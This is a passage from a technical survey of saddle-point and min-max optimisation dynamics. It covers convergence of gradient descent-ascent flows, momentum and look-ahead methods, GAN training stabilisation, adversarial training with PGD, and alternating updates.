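dλ/dt = (max{λ + ρg(x), 0} − λ)/ρ.

When λ + ρg(x) is positive, the right-hand side is g(x), as before. When that sum is negative, the right-hand side is −λ/ρ, so the multiplier slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it. Qu and Li adopted this version partly because MATLAB's solvers had numerical problems with the projected flow.

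### Which motions can persist

Strict curvature in x or in y guarantees convergence, but the flow often converges without it. Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*, determined exactly what else it can do when f is convex-concave with continuous second derivatives and the variables are unconstrained. Monotonicity implies that two paths never move apart. Every path therefore approaches a motion that keeps a constant distance from each saddle point. Holding and Lestas proved that all these limiting motions obey a linear equation, even if f is far from quadratic:

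dx/dt = −C(y − y*), dy/dt = Cᵀ(x − x*),

where C is the matrix of mixed second derivatives of f at the saddle point.

The core of the proof is geometric. Suppose z(t) moves at a constant distance r from z*, and a second path starts halfway between them. The second path always stays within r/2 of both z* and z(t), so it must remain at their midpoint and move at half the velocity of z(t). The same argument works for every other fraction, so F grows in proportion to the distance along each line from z* to the moving point. Because the distance r is constant, the curvature of f in x or in y then contributes nothing to F, which leaves only the mixed derivatives.

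To prove convergence, it is therefore enough to rule out circular motions that avoid all the curvature. For an analytic cost c(x) with linear constraints Ax = b, their theorem implies that the flow can circle exactly when some direction v satisfies AᵀAv = ω²v with ω ≠ 0 and c is linear along the whole line through x* in that direction.

With the cost x₁²/2 and the constraint x₁ + x₂ = 1, the Lagrangian is not strictly convex in x because the cost is flat in x₂. The flow still converges because the cost is curved along (1, 1), the only direction to test. Its errors decay like e^(−0.215t). The curvature in x₁ also damps x₂ because both variables respond to the same multiplier.

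A sender with two routes shows the opposite case. Suppose the utility depends only on the total rate x₁ + x₂, and each route has one link with capacity cᵢ. While both multipliers are positive, the differences obey

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(λ₁ − λ₂),

d(λ₁ − λ₂)/dt = (x₁ − x₂) − (c₁ − c₂).

This is the same circular motion as in the xy example. The total rate settles, but traffic keeps shifting back and forth between the routes. Holding and Lestas mention multi-path routing as an application where such oscillations can occur.

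If the two links adjust their prices at different speeds, the oscillation dies out. It could persist only if the total rate and the sum of the prices both stayed constant. A shift of traffic between the routes would then have to change the two prices by equal and opposite amounts, which can't happen when the speeds differ. Holding and Lestas show that rescaling the variables turns a flow with different speeds into an ordinary one, so the same test applies.

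Their theorem also shows that if small disturbances around one saddle point die out, that point is the only saddle point and every path converges to it. An engineer can therefore check the second derivatives at the solution instead of simulating from many starting points.

*A Unified Analysis of Saddle Flow Dynamics* (You, Liu and Mallada, 2024) gives a convergence condition that does not require second derivatives. There must be a nonnegative quantity h that is at most the shortfall in the saddle inequalities, and any path on which h stays at zero must be stationary. In the example with x₁ + x₂ = 1, h can be x₁²/2. If x₁ stays at zero, its equation forces λ to be zero, and the equation for λ then forces x₂ to be 1.

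You and colleagues also modify the flow so that it converges for every convex-concave function with a saddle point, including bilinear ones. Each variable gets a companion variable, and a quadratic penalty pulls the two together. For xy with a penalty weight of 1, the equations for x and its companion x̂ are

dx/dt = −y − (x − x̂), dx̂/dt = x − x̂,

and y and ŷ follow the matching pair. The companion lags behind when x moves in a circle, and the pull toward it damps the motion. The slowest part of the error decays like e^(−0.134t).

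### Noise on a circular motion

Real networks never follow the flow exactly. Holding and Lestas add white noise, which pushes every variable in a new random direction at each instant. They prove that if the limiting motions cover an infinite straight line, the expected squared distance from the saddle point grows without bound, from any starting point and for any noise strength above zero. For a quadratic f, any circular motion meets this condition. An infinite line of saddle points also meets it, since nothing opposes a drift along the line.

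For f = xy the calculation is short. Let the noise add an independent random amount with variance ε²h to each coordinate during a short time h. The flow only rotates the point, which leaves x² + y² unchanged. The noise has mean zero whatever the position, so on average it adds exactly its own variance, 2ε²h. Therefore

expected (x² + y²) at time t = (x² + y² at time 0) + 2ε²t.

If the motion starts at the saddle point with ε = 0.01, the expected squared distance from that point reaches 1 after 5,000 units of time. Weaker noise slows this growth but doesn't stop it. The general proof uses the component of z along a direction that rotates with the circular motion. Without noise, this component stays constant, so nothing removes the variance that the noise adds.

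With the same noise but a curved objective, as in the Lagrangian x²/2 + λ(x − 1), the expected squared distance to the saddle point instead settles at 2.5ε², which is 0.00025 for ε = 0.01. A later section covers the same noise in discrete methods.

### Exponential rates for constrained problems

Convergence alone may be too slow to be useful. Qu and Li proved an exponential rate for minimising a cost c(x) subject to Ax = b. They assume that c is μ-strongly convex, that its gradient has Lipschitz constant ℓ, and that the rows of A are linearly independent. Let a₁ and a₂ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of AAᵀ, and let the multipliers run at a relative speed r, so that dλ/dt = r(Ax − b). The errors in x and λ are then at most a constant times

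e^(−kt), where k = (a₁/8)·min{r/ℓ, μ/a₂}.

Faster multipliers improve this guarantee only until r reaches ℓμ/a₂. Nearly redundant constraints make a₁ small and weaken it.

For the cost x²/2 with the constraint x = 1, all these constants equal 1. At r = 1 the theorem guarantees a decay of e^(−t/8), while the true decay is e^(−t/2).

The proof needs a different Lyapunov function, because the squared distance pauses whenever x passes through 1 and so cannot shrink by a fixed proportion per unit of time. At r = 1 the errors u = x − 1 and v = λ + 1 obey du/dt = −u − v, dv/dt = u. Their product uv supplies what is missing, because

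d(uv)/dt = u² − uv − v²

contains −v². When x is momentarily correct and the multiplier is wrong, the multiplier is already pushing x away, and uv registers the push. Adding this product gives V = u² + uv + v², for which

dV/dt = −V

exactly. V therefore decays like e^(−t) and the errors like e^(−t/2), which is the true rate.

Qu and Li use 4u² + 2uv + 4v² here because their function must work for every cost and constraint matrix with the same constants. For a nonlinear cost, they write the change in the gradient as a matrix times x − x*. This matrix varies along the path, but its eigenvalues stay between μ and ℓ, and one quadratic function works for all such matrices.

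Saoud (2025), in *Composite Lyapunov Criteria for Stability and Convergence with Applications to Optimization Dynamics*, generalizes the same device. If one function V₁ falls at rate at least N₁, and a second function V₂ falls at rate at least N₂ − KN₁, for some constant K and nonnegative N₁ and N₂, then V₁ + V₂/(1 + K) falls at rate at least (N₁ + N₂)/(1 + K). In the example, V₁ = (u² + v²)/2 and V₂ = uv satisfy these conditions with N₁ = u², N₂ = v²/2 and K = 3/2. This method avoids the separate argument about pauses that earlier convergence proofs needed.

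Stopping a multiplier at zero never slows the decrease in squared distance, as the original distance argument showed. But it can increase the cross term, so the two effects may conflict. Qu and Li conjecture that the projected flow is not exponentially stable, though a failure of this one Lyapunov function is not strong evidence for that.

For their version without projection, they do prove an exponential rate under linear inequality constraints, but the guarantee is very weak. When all the constants equal 1, as for minimising x²/2 subject to x ≥ 1, it gives e^(−t/80), while the true decay near the solution is close to e^(−t). The guaranteed exponent also contains a factor no larger than (μ/ℓ)⁴, which shrinks it by at least a factor of 10,000 for an objective with ℓ/μ = 10.

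### Rates with less curvature, and with more

Many engineering costs are curved in only some of their variables. Chen and Li (2019), in *Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics with Non-Strong Convexity*, consider a cost a(x) + b(w) with the constraint Ax + Bw = d, where a is strongly convex, b is merely convex and A has independent rows. They prove exponential convergence if b is quadratic, which includes b = 0. For other functions b, they prove it if some γ > 0 satisfies

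‖B(w − w′)‖² + ⟨∇b(w) − ∇b(w′), w − w′⟩ ≥ γ‖w − w′‖² for all w and w′.

The constraint must therefore connect any flat direction of b to the rest of the problem. The earlier example with x₁ + x₂ = 1 satisfies both conditions. If b has the required curvature only at the solution, paths that converge to the solution still eventually do so at an exponential rate.

Chen and Li also show that if x converges geometrically under GDA, then λ and Bw converge at least as fast. So an engineer who cares only about x must still make sure that the other variables do not oscillate.

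Inequality constraints make convergence harder to analyze because they add no damping while inactive. Li and colleagues model the dynamics as switching between linear systems depending on which constraints are active. Switching can cause instability even when each system is stable, so they look for one quadratic function that decreases under all of them. They rely mainly on a theorem that two stable systems share such a function if and only if some quadratic function strictly decreases under one and does not increase under the other. They add the constraints one at a time and apply the theorem at each stage.

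Using this approach, they prove that x converges exponentially in Qu and Li's flow without requiring strong convexity everywhere. This relaxes the requirement only modestly, since the cost may be flat only where every constraint is tight or violated, and even there it must be curved in the directions that the constraints do not control. For curved constraints, You and colleagues report that the best known estimates depend on the starting point.

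When f is strongly curved in both x and y, the squared distance is sufficient and the rate is simple. If f is μ-strongly convex in x and q-strongly concave in y, the strengthened monotonicity inequality gives

‖z(t) − z*‖ ≤ e^(−min{μ, q}t)‖z(0) − z*‖.

This lower bound on the speed, which You and colleagues also prove for projected flows, is exact for μx²/2 + bxy − μy²/2. For a Lagrangian, q = 0 and the bound is useless, even though the flow may converge exponentially.

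They can recover a useful bound by moving some of the curvature from x to y. Their proximal flow replaces f(x, y) with

f̃(u, y) = minimum over x of f(x, y) + (ρ/2)‖x − u‖²,

which has the same saddle points. For x²/2 + λ(x − 1), the new function has curvature ρ/(1 + ρ) in u and 1/(1 + ρ) in λ. At ρ = 1 both equal 1/2, and the simple bound gives the true rate of e^(−t/2). The price is a minimisation over x at every instant.

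### Flows with momentum

For minimising a single convex function, Yurii Nesterov's accelerated method reaches an error of order 1/T² after T steps, compared with 1/T for gradient descent. Its continuous counterpart is a ball rolling downhill with gradually decreasing friction. Carrying this idea over to saddle points is difficult because momentum makes rotation worse. On xy, a ball with constant friction γ follows

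d²x/dt² + γ·dx/dt = −y, d²y/dt² + γ·dy/dt = x,

and it spirals outward for every γ, however large. At γ = 1 the distance grows like e^(0.3t).

Look-ahead again provides a repair. He and Fang (2026), in *Fast primal-dual methods for convex-concave bilinear saddle point problems*, analyse a flow for functions of the form g(x) + yᵀAx − h(y), with convex g and h:

d²x/dt² + (α/t)·dx/dt + ∇g(x) + Aᵀ(y + θt·dy/dt) = 0,

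d²y/dt² + (α/t)·dy/dt + ∇h(y) − A(x + θt·dx/dt) = 0.

Here α ≥ 3 and θ lies between 1/(α − 1) and 1/2. As in Kose's repair, each variable responds to a forecast of the other, but here the forecast extends further ahead as time passes. Earlier work had shown that f(x, y*) − f(x*, y) falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/t². He and Fang prove that the whole path also converges to a saddle point, and that this difference falls strictly faster than 1/t² when α > 3. The case α = 3 is delicate even for minimising one function, where they cite an AI-assisted analysis for the convergence of the path.

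The quantity f(x, y*) − f(x*, y) is a weak measure of convergence. For f(x, y) = xy it is zero everywhere, so its 1/t² rate gives no information about convergence. The convergence of the path is informative here. With α = 3 and θ = 1/2, the distance to the saddle point falls like 1/t², whereas the plain flow circles the saddle point at a constant distance.

*Accelerated primal-dual dynamics and algorithms for strongly convex-concave bilinear saddle point problems* (Zhang, Xiao and He, 2026) assumes that g is μ-strongly convex and h only convex. It uses constant friction, 2√μ for x and √μ for y, and multiplies the forces on y by a growing factor β(t). If β(t) grows like e^(√μ·t), the same measure falls like e^(−√μ·t) and the distance of x from x* falls like e^(−√μ·t/2). For small μ, √μ is much larger than μ. For example, it is 0.01 when μ = 0.0001. The path converges even if several values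 of y are optimal.

Continuous-time rates are easy to overrate, because running the motion faster improves them without improving any algorithm. Zhang and colleagues recall that a growing force gives exponential decay for a single convex function, even without strong convexity. By the time √μ·t = 10, their β(t) may have grown by a factor of 22,000, and an ordinary explicit simulation would need shorter and shorter steps as it grows.

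Both papers therefore also derive discrete methods and prove matching rates for them. He and Fang's method reaches order 1/T² in the weak measure. The 1/T limit from the previous section does not apply here, because it concerns the full gap and methods that only combine gradients, while each of He and Fang's steps also solves a quadratic minimisation problem in x.

### From the flow back to finite steps

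Exponential convergence of the flow carries over to GDA when the step size is small. In the example with cost x²/2 and constraint x = 1, each GDA step multiplies V = u² + uv + v² by exactly

1 − η + η².

The −η comes from the flow and the η² from taking a straight step along a curved path. In general, if a quadratic Lyapunov function decays at rate k along the flow, each step multiplies it by at most 1 − kη + Kη², for some constant K. For small η, the kη term is larger than the Kη² term, so the errors shrink geometrically. If the guaranteed k is lower than the true rate, steps chosen from this bound will be unnecessarily short.

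Su, Shi and Sun (2019), in *Contraction Analysis on Primal-Dual Gradient Optimization*, analyze the discrete steps directly, without going through the flow. Contraction analysis is a way to test whether any two runs of a method move closer together, in a suitably chosen measure of distance. Their measure also contains a term that mixes x with the multipliers. For the example, it reduces to V when both variables use the same step size. Their theorem then covers η below 1/2. Its best guarantee is at η = 1/4, where each step reduces V to at most 15/16 of its previous value. At that rate, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 214 steps. GDA actually needs about 67 at that step size, and it converges for every η below 1.

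When the flow only circles, k = 0 and the terms of order η² decide the outcome. Haihao Lu's high-resolution equations keep these terms by describing each discrete method with its own flow, which depends on η. To find the equation for GDA, look for a velocity −F(z) + ηG(z) whose path, after a time η, lands on the GDA point z − ηF(z) up to errors of order η³. Over that time the path bends by (η²/2)J(z)F(z), where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. The correction G has to cancel this bend, so

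GDA: dz/dt = −F(z) − (η/2)J(z)F(z).

An extragradient step lands at z − ηF(z) + η²J(z)F(z) to the same accuracy, which reverses the sign:

extragradient: dz/dt = −F(z) + (η/2)J(z)F(z).

On xy, F rotates z by a quarter turn and J rotates it by another, so J(z)F(z) = −z. The equations become

GDA: dz/dt = −F(z) + (η/2)z,

extragradient: dz/dt = −F(z) − (η/2)z.

The equation for GDA adds an outward term to the circular motion, and the equation for extragradient adds an inward term of equal size. At η = 0.1, these equations predict that 1,000 steps of GDA multiply the distance from the saddle point by 148, and the true factor is 145. For extragradient, the predicted factor is 0.0067 and the true factor is 0.0069.

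The implicit step and Popov's method have the same equation as extragradient to this order, so Popov's method and extragradient make almost equal progress per step on xy at η = 0.1. At η = 0.5, the omitted higher-order terms are large enough to make their progress differ.

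## From 2014: Generative adversarial networks and adversarial training

From 2014, machine learning took up saddle-point problems on a large scale, mostly without the convexity that convergence proofs need. That year Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, showed how to train two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise r into a sample G(r), such as an image. The discriminator D receives either a real example u or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

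V = average of log D(u) + average of log(1 − D(G(r))).

Let q be the distribution of the real data and p the distribution of the generator's samples. The best discriminator against a fixed p outputs q(u)/(q(u) + p(u)) at each point u. Substituting this into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between p and q that is zero only when they are equal. At the solution, therefore, p equals q and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

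The value function V is linear in the generator's distribution p and concave in the discriminator D, so the game would be convex-concave if the players could choose p and D freely. The 2014 convergence argument relies on this freedom and on the discriminator reaching its best response before each small change in p. Under these assumptions, the generator descends a convex function of p with a single minimum.

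In practice, training meets neither condition. The generator can change only its network's weights, and V is not convex in those. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the convergence results do not apply to networks for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues also took only one discriminator step per generator step in their experiments, because fully optimising the discriminator each time would take too much computation and cause it to overfit a finite dataset.

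Many generative adversarial networks (GANs) are not zero-sum. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated samples with near certainty, which leaves the generator's original objective, log(1 − D(G(r))), almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(r)) instead. This gives stronger gradients and the same stationary points, but the generator and discriminator no longer optimise the same function f.

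### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to one parameter per player. Every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs the same number x. The discriminator gives a point u the score yu and tries to score generated points higher than real ones. With the original GAN loss, the objective is

f(x, y) = −log(1 + e^(−xy)) − log 2,

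and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). The gradient operator is

F(x, y) = c·(y, −x), where c = 1/(1 + e^(xy)).

This is the operator of xy multiplied by a positive number c, so the flow again circles the origin at a constant distance. Each GDA step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η²c², which exceeds 1 for every step size. At the origin c = 1/2, and the matrix of derivatives of −F has rows (0, −1/2) and (1/2, 0), with eigenvalues ±i/2. The GDA step therefore has eigenvalues 1 ± iη/2, with absolute value √(1 + η²/4), so simultaneous training does not converge even when it starts very close to the equilibrium. Alternating steps settled into cycles in the paper's simulations.

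The cause is the same pause that complicated the proofs of the 1950s. When x = 0 the generator is perfect, but the gradient in y is zero, so the discriminator's slope does not flatten and pushes x away again.

Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved local convergence for data spread smoothly over the whole space. Natural images probably occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. In directions leading out of this part, the real data do not push the discriminator's slope toward zero, as in the example.

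### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty supplies that reason. Subtract (γ/2)y² from the discriminator's objective, where y is the slope of its score. The eigenvalues at the origin now solve

s² + γs + 1/4 = 0, so s = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every γ > 0, so training converges locally if the steps are small enough. For γ up to 1, the step size η must be less than 4γ, so a weak penalty requires small steps. At γ = 1 both eigenvalues are −1/2 and the rotation disappears. A much heavier penalty slows training because one eigenvalue approaches zero. At γ = 10 it is about −0.025. Like the quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian, this penalty damps the flow without moving the solution.

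For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the average squared length of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. Their R₁ penalty takes the average over real data and R₂ over generated data. They prove that GDA with either penalty converges at a linear rate when it starts near the equilibrium, assuming that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small deviation.

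The choice of target slope affects whether training converges. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with an unbounded score and limits its slope, which turns the one-parameter example into xy with a bounded y. A popular version, WGAN-GP, penalises slopes whose length differs from 1. This keeps pushing the discriminator away from the flat solution, and training on the example does not converge. But WGAN-GP has worked well on real images, as Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge, so a method that fails on the example can still be useful.

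In their own experiments, penalties helped more on large problems than on small ones. On four two-dimensional datasets with six architectures, training with R₁ or R₂ came only slightly closer to the true distribution than training without a penalty. The penalised methods also had three times as many settings from which to choose the best result, which could explain part of this small gap. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, unpenalised training soon produced only a few kinds of image, while training with R₁ stayed stable.

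### Consensus optimisation

The same group had tried a different repair a year earlier in *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017). They noted that when the flow has eigenvalues −a ± bi, GDA converges locally only with steps shorter than 2a/(a² + b²), which is about 0.02 for a = 0.01 and b = 1. They found many eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis in a trained GAN.

Their method, consensus optimisation, adds (γ/2)‖F(z)‖² to the loss of both players. With J the matrix of derivatives of F, the flow becomes

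dz/dt = −F(z) − γJ(z)ᵀF(z).

For the objective xy, consensus optimisation adds the term −γz, which pulls directly toward the origin. Extragradient's high-resolution equation contains the same term with γ = η/2. In consensus optimisation, the user can choose γ independently of the step size η, but each step must differentiate through a gradient.

A large γ is risky because it attracts the iterates to any point where F is zero. For f = −x²/2 + y²/2, the origin is the worst choice for both players, and the ordinary flow dz/dt = z moves away from it. Consensus optimisation gives dz/dt = (1 − γ)z, which converges to the origin when γ > 1.

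The first experiment used eight narrow clusters of points arranged in a circle. After 20,000 steps, simultaneous training was still jumping between clusters, while consensus optimisation had converged smoothly to the target. The main image test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the inception score, which is high when a separate classifier can label each generated image confidently and the labels are varied.

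Consensus optimisation scored slightly higher than alternating training with three convolutional layers and much higher with four. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the alternating runs used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and the consensus runs did not. Mescheder and colleagues also used γ = 0.1 for one network and γ = 10 for the other.

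In supplementary tests that compared methods on the same architectures, consensus optimisation trained several networks without batch normalisation, including one on which simultaneous training failed completely and alternating training produced repetitive images. It struggled on the standard network with batch normalisation. The tests therefore show that consensus optimisation makes training more stable on difficult networks, but they do not show an advantage over the usual training method on the network for which that method was developed.

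### Optimistic updates

In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) trained GANs with the one-gradient look-ahead that Popov had published in 1980. In their simplest test, the generator had to learn the mean of a normal distribution. GDA cycled around the mean. Adding momentum, a WGAN-GP penalty or extra discriminator steps only narrowed the cycle, while optimistic steps, which use the look-ahead, converged.

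A second test used short DNA sequences. Daskalakis and colleagues drew 40,000 sequences of six letters from a known distribution, so they could measure exactly how far the generator's output was from that distribution. They trained 50 networks for each combination of method and learning rate. When they chose the stopping point and learning rate by the discriminator's loss on held-out data, optimistic gradient steps came closer to the true distribution than ordinary steps with or without momentum. At the end of training, the best method was an optimistic version of Adam, a widely used optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight.

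On CIFAR-10, optimistic Adam with one discriminator step per generator step achieved a higher inception score than ordinary Adam with five. This comparison was repeated 35 times. Ordinary Adam with one discriminator step did poorly.

All methods on CIFAR-10 used the same learning rate and other settings, taken from earlier work with ordinary Adam, so special tuning cannot explain the new method's lead. But ordinary Adam might do better at a different learning rate, especially with one discriminator step. The DNA test is stronger evidence because it covers several learning rates and has a known answer, although its networks and data are very small.

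### Extrapolation and averaging

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, tuned every method separately, searching extensively over Adam's settings. They ran each method with five random seeds for 500,000 generator updates and recorded the best inception score in each run. ExtraAdam is Adam with an extragradient step, and PastExtraAdam reuses the previous gradient, as in Popov's method. The averages below are uniform averages of the network weights.

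| Method | Small network | Small, averaged | ResNet | ResNet, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 6.05 | 5.85 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps | 5.45 | 5.72 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| ExtraAdam | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| PastExtraAdam | 5.98 | 6.07 | 7.84 | 8.01 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 5.80 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

The ResNet is a larger network with shortcut connections, trained with the WGAN-GP loss. Each form of look-ahead scored 0.3 to 0.5 higher than simultaneous Adam on this network, while most standard deviations were about 0.1 or 0.2. The methods were tuned separately, so poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain the gains. Averaging helped just as much, raising the score of Adam with five discriminator steps by 0.44, more than ExtraAdam gained over simultaneous Adam without averaging.

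The results for the small network fit the theory less well. ExtraAdam again gained 0.33, but both methods that reuse an old gradient scored below simultaneous Adam. These two methods converge about as fast per step as extragradient on convex-concave problems, so they should also have improved on simultaneous Adam if better convergence explained the gains. ExtraAdam also computed twice as many gradients as simultaneous Adam over the same number of updates.

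In these ResNet runs, the uniform average beat both the last iterate and an exponential average. This is surprising because uniform averaging risks mixing incompatible networks. The weights visited during training must have been similar enough to combine.

*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) also found that an extragradient step stabilised Adam on CIFAR-10, where scores otherwise fell noticeably later in training. None of these image experiments measured convergence directly, though the stabilisation looks like a convergence effect. A higher inception score indicates better samples by one criterion, but it doesn't measure distance to an equilibrium, which may not exist for neural networks. The results support look-ahead and averaging as useful training techniques, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from suppressing rotation.

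### Adversarial training and Danskin's theorem

Training a classifier to withstand small changes to its inputs is also a min-max problem, but its adversary is much easier to handle. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimise over the weights x the average over training examples of

max over permitted changes y of loss(x; u + y, v),

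where u is an image and v its correct label. The adversary needs only a small change to each image, so the trainer can afford to search for a new one before every weight update. The search starts at a random permitted change. Each step then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and the method clips the result to the permitted range. This is projected gradient ascent, usually called PGD.

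Danskin's theorem, from 1967, then gives the gradient for the weights. Let φ(x) be the maximum of f(x, y) over a closed, bounded set of y, let f and its gradient in x be continuous, and suppose a single y* attains the maximum. Then

∇φ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y*).

A small change in x also moves y*, but this movement has no first-order effect on the value of f because f is at its maximum in y. The trainer can therefore treat the attacked images as ordinary training data. The method is gradient descent on the single function φ, and recomputing the adversary's response at each step prevents the rotation that a lagging response can cause. Uzawa's method avoids rotation in the same way, and the 2014 argument for GANs relied on this idea too.

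The earlier example of a model that multiplies its input by x illustrates the theorem and its limits. Let the input and target both be 1 and let the adversary shift the input by at most 0.1, so that f = (x(1 + y) − 1)². At x = 0.5 the worst shift is −0.1, and the theorem gives φ a slope of −0.99. The smallest worst-case error is 0.01, at x = 1. There is no saddle point, but descent on φ still leads to x = 1. The shifts 0.1 and −0.1 are equally bad there, so φ has a kink, and descent settles exactly only if its steps shrink.

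If x and y take small simultaneous steps from (0.5, 0), y moves to −0.1 and stays there while x rises to 1.11. The training error falls to zero, but a shift of +0.1 would produce an error of 0.049, almost five times the lowest achievable worst-case error. A full inner search from a fresh random start prevents this because it often finds the other endpoint. With small steps, x then hovers around 0.995, where the worst-case error is 0.011.

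Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their losses are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The maxima were far apart but had nearly equal losses, so almost any of them made a good training example. During training, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

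### The cost of a strong attack, and the failure of a weak one

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A normally trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack. A network trained against 40-step PGD had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

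Robustness was harder to achieve on CIFAR-10. With pixel changes of up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, training against seven-step PGD gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same network reached 95.2% on clean images with normal training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points.

Adversarial training also takes more computation. Every weight update requires one gradient for each inner step and another for the weights, for a total of eight on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST. Robust classification needs a larger network too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

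Training with a one-step attack would save most of the computation, but it can fail when the permitted changes are large. Networks trained this way learned to recognise the narrow set of images that the attack produced, but they did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. When the permitted changes are small, the loss is nearly linear in the input, so one step finds almost the same attack as several.

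Testing with a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier report of 70% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.7. An adversary with that much freedom can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could achieve that accuracy. PGD gives only an empirical guarantee. The claim that no other gradient-based attack will do much better is a conjecture based on the similar losses of the maxima PGD finds.

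### What remains in use

The gradient penalty has been the most lasting fix for GAN training. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) builds a modern baseline on a loss that compares each generated sample with a real one, which helps prevent the generator from ignoring parts of the data. On the Dirac-GAN, however, this loss reduces to the same function of xy, and the paper proves that training without a penalty can still fail to converge. It therefore adds the zero-centred gradient penalties R₁ and R₂, for which the convergence theory is still only local.

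Exponential averages of the weights also became standard, notably in the StyleGAN family of image generators, which combined them with R₁ and ordinary Adam steps. Extragradient and optimistic steps never became the default. Shugart and Altschuler's recent method of using negative step sizes approximates the effect of consensus optimisation without second derivatives.

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image through many small denoising steps, replaced GANs as the main method of image generation in the early 2020s. Adversarial losses are still used to make diffusion models faster. Stability AI's SDXL Turbo, released in 2023, produces an image in one to four steps. Its training combines a loss that moves its output toward that of a slower diffusion model with a loss from a discriminator, which itself has an R₁ penalty. The first loss alone tends to give blurred images, because a model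 with so few steps averages several plausible results. The discriminator easily detects this blur. The fast model also starts from the weights of a trained diffusion model, so it begins much closer to a good solution than a GAN with random initial weights.

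## From 2018: Alternating updates, negative momentum and negative step sizes

Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method correct GDA with look-ahead. From 2018, several papers studied whether GDA could converge without look-ahead if it treated x and y differently. A step along −F updates x and y simultaneously and by the same rule, and the simplest change is to update them in turn.

### Taking turns

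In alternating GDA, x moves first and y responds to the new x. On f = xy, one step is

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx′ = ηx + (1 − η²)y.

The matrix of this step has rows (1, −η) and (η, 1 − η²), so its determinant is (1 − η²) + η² = 1. A simultaneous step multiplies areas by 1 + η², but an alternating step preserves them. For η between 0 and 2, both eigenvalues are complex with absolute value 1, so the iterates spiral neither outward nor inward. They stay on an ellipse, because a step does not change

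x² − ηxy + y².

From (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the distance to the saddle point stays between 0.89 and 1.16 for ever.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the same behaviour for every bilinear function xᵀBy. They state that the iterates are bounded for η‖B‖ ≤ 2, but the inequality has to be strict. On xy with η = 2, the iterates (1, 0), (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6), … grow without bound. Below the limit, from almost every starting point, the iterates return arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. Physicists call the same update leapfrog integration and use it to simulate planetary orbits because it nearly conserves energy over very long times.

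Alternation does make the averages converge quickly. Compare player one's choices with any fixed choice u. Since x′ = x − ηBy,

(x + x′ − 2u)ᵀBy = (‖x − u‖² − ‖x′ − u‖²)/η.

The left-hand side is the sum of player one's losses before and after its move, minus the losses u would have given at those two times. Over a whole run, the right-hand sides cancel in pairs, so the total, called the regret, is at most ‖x(0) − u‖²/η. The corresponding bound for simultaneous GDA has an extra term that grows with every step. The bound here holds whatever player two does, although a large final move by player two could raise the regret if the sum included it.

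When both players alternate, the iterates are bounded and no such move occurs. Bailey (2021), in *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games*, used this to prove that the averaged iterates approach the set of solutions at rate 1/T with a fixed step size. On xy, the displacement argument used for simultaneous GDA also bounds the averages of alternating GDA. With η = 0.5 and starting from (1, 0), the average is within 4.6/T of the saddle point, or 0.005 after 1,000 steps. Bailey's theorem allows steps four times as large as the corresponding theory allows for the optimistic gradient method. In Bailey's experiments, alternating GDA's averages were about 2.6 times closer to the solutions.

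### Alternation with strong curvature

When f is strongly convex-concave, alternation also makes the iterates themselves converge faster. In the earlier example, 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², κ is about 10. The determinant of an alternating step is (1 − 0.1η)², and the eigenvalues are complex for η up to about 1.8, so the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.1η per step on average. At η = 1, a thousandfold reduction takes about 66 steps, whereas simultaneous GDA needs 1,389 at its best step size. Both methods compute one gradient in x and one in y per step.

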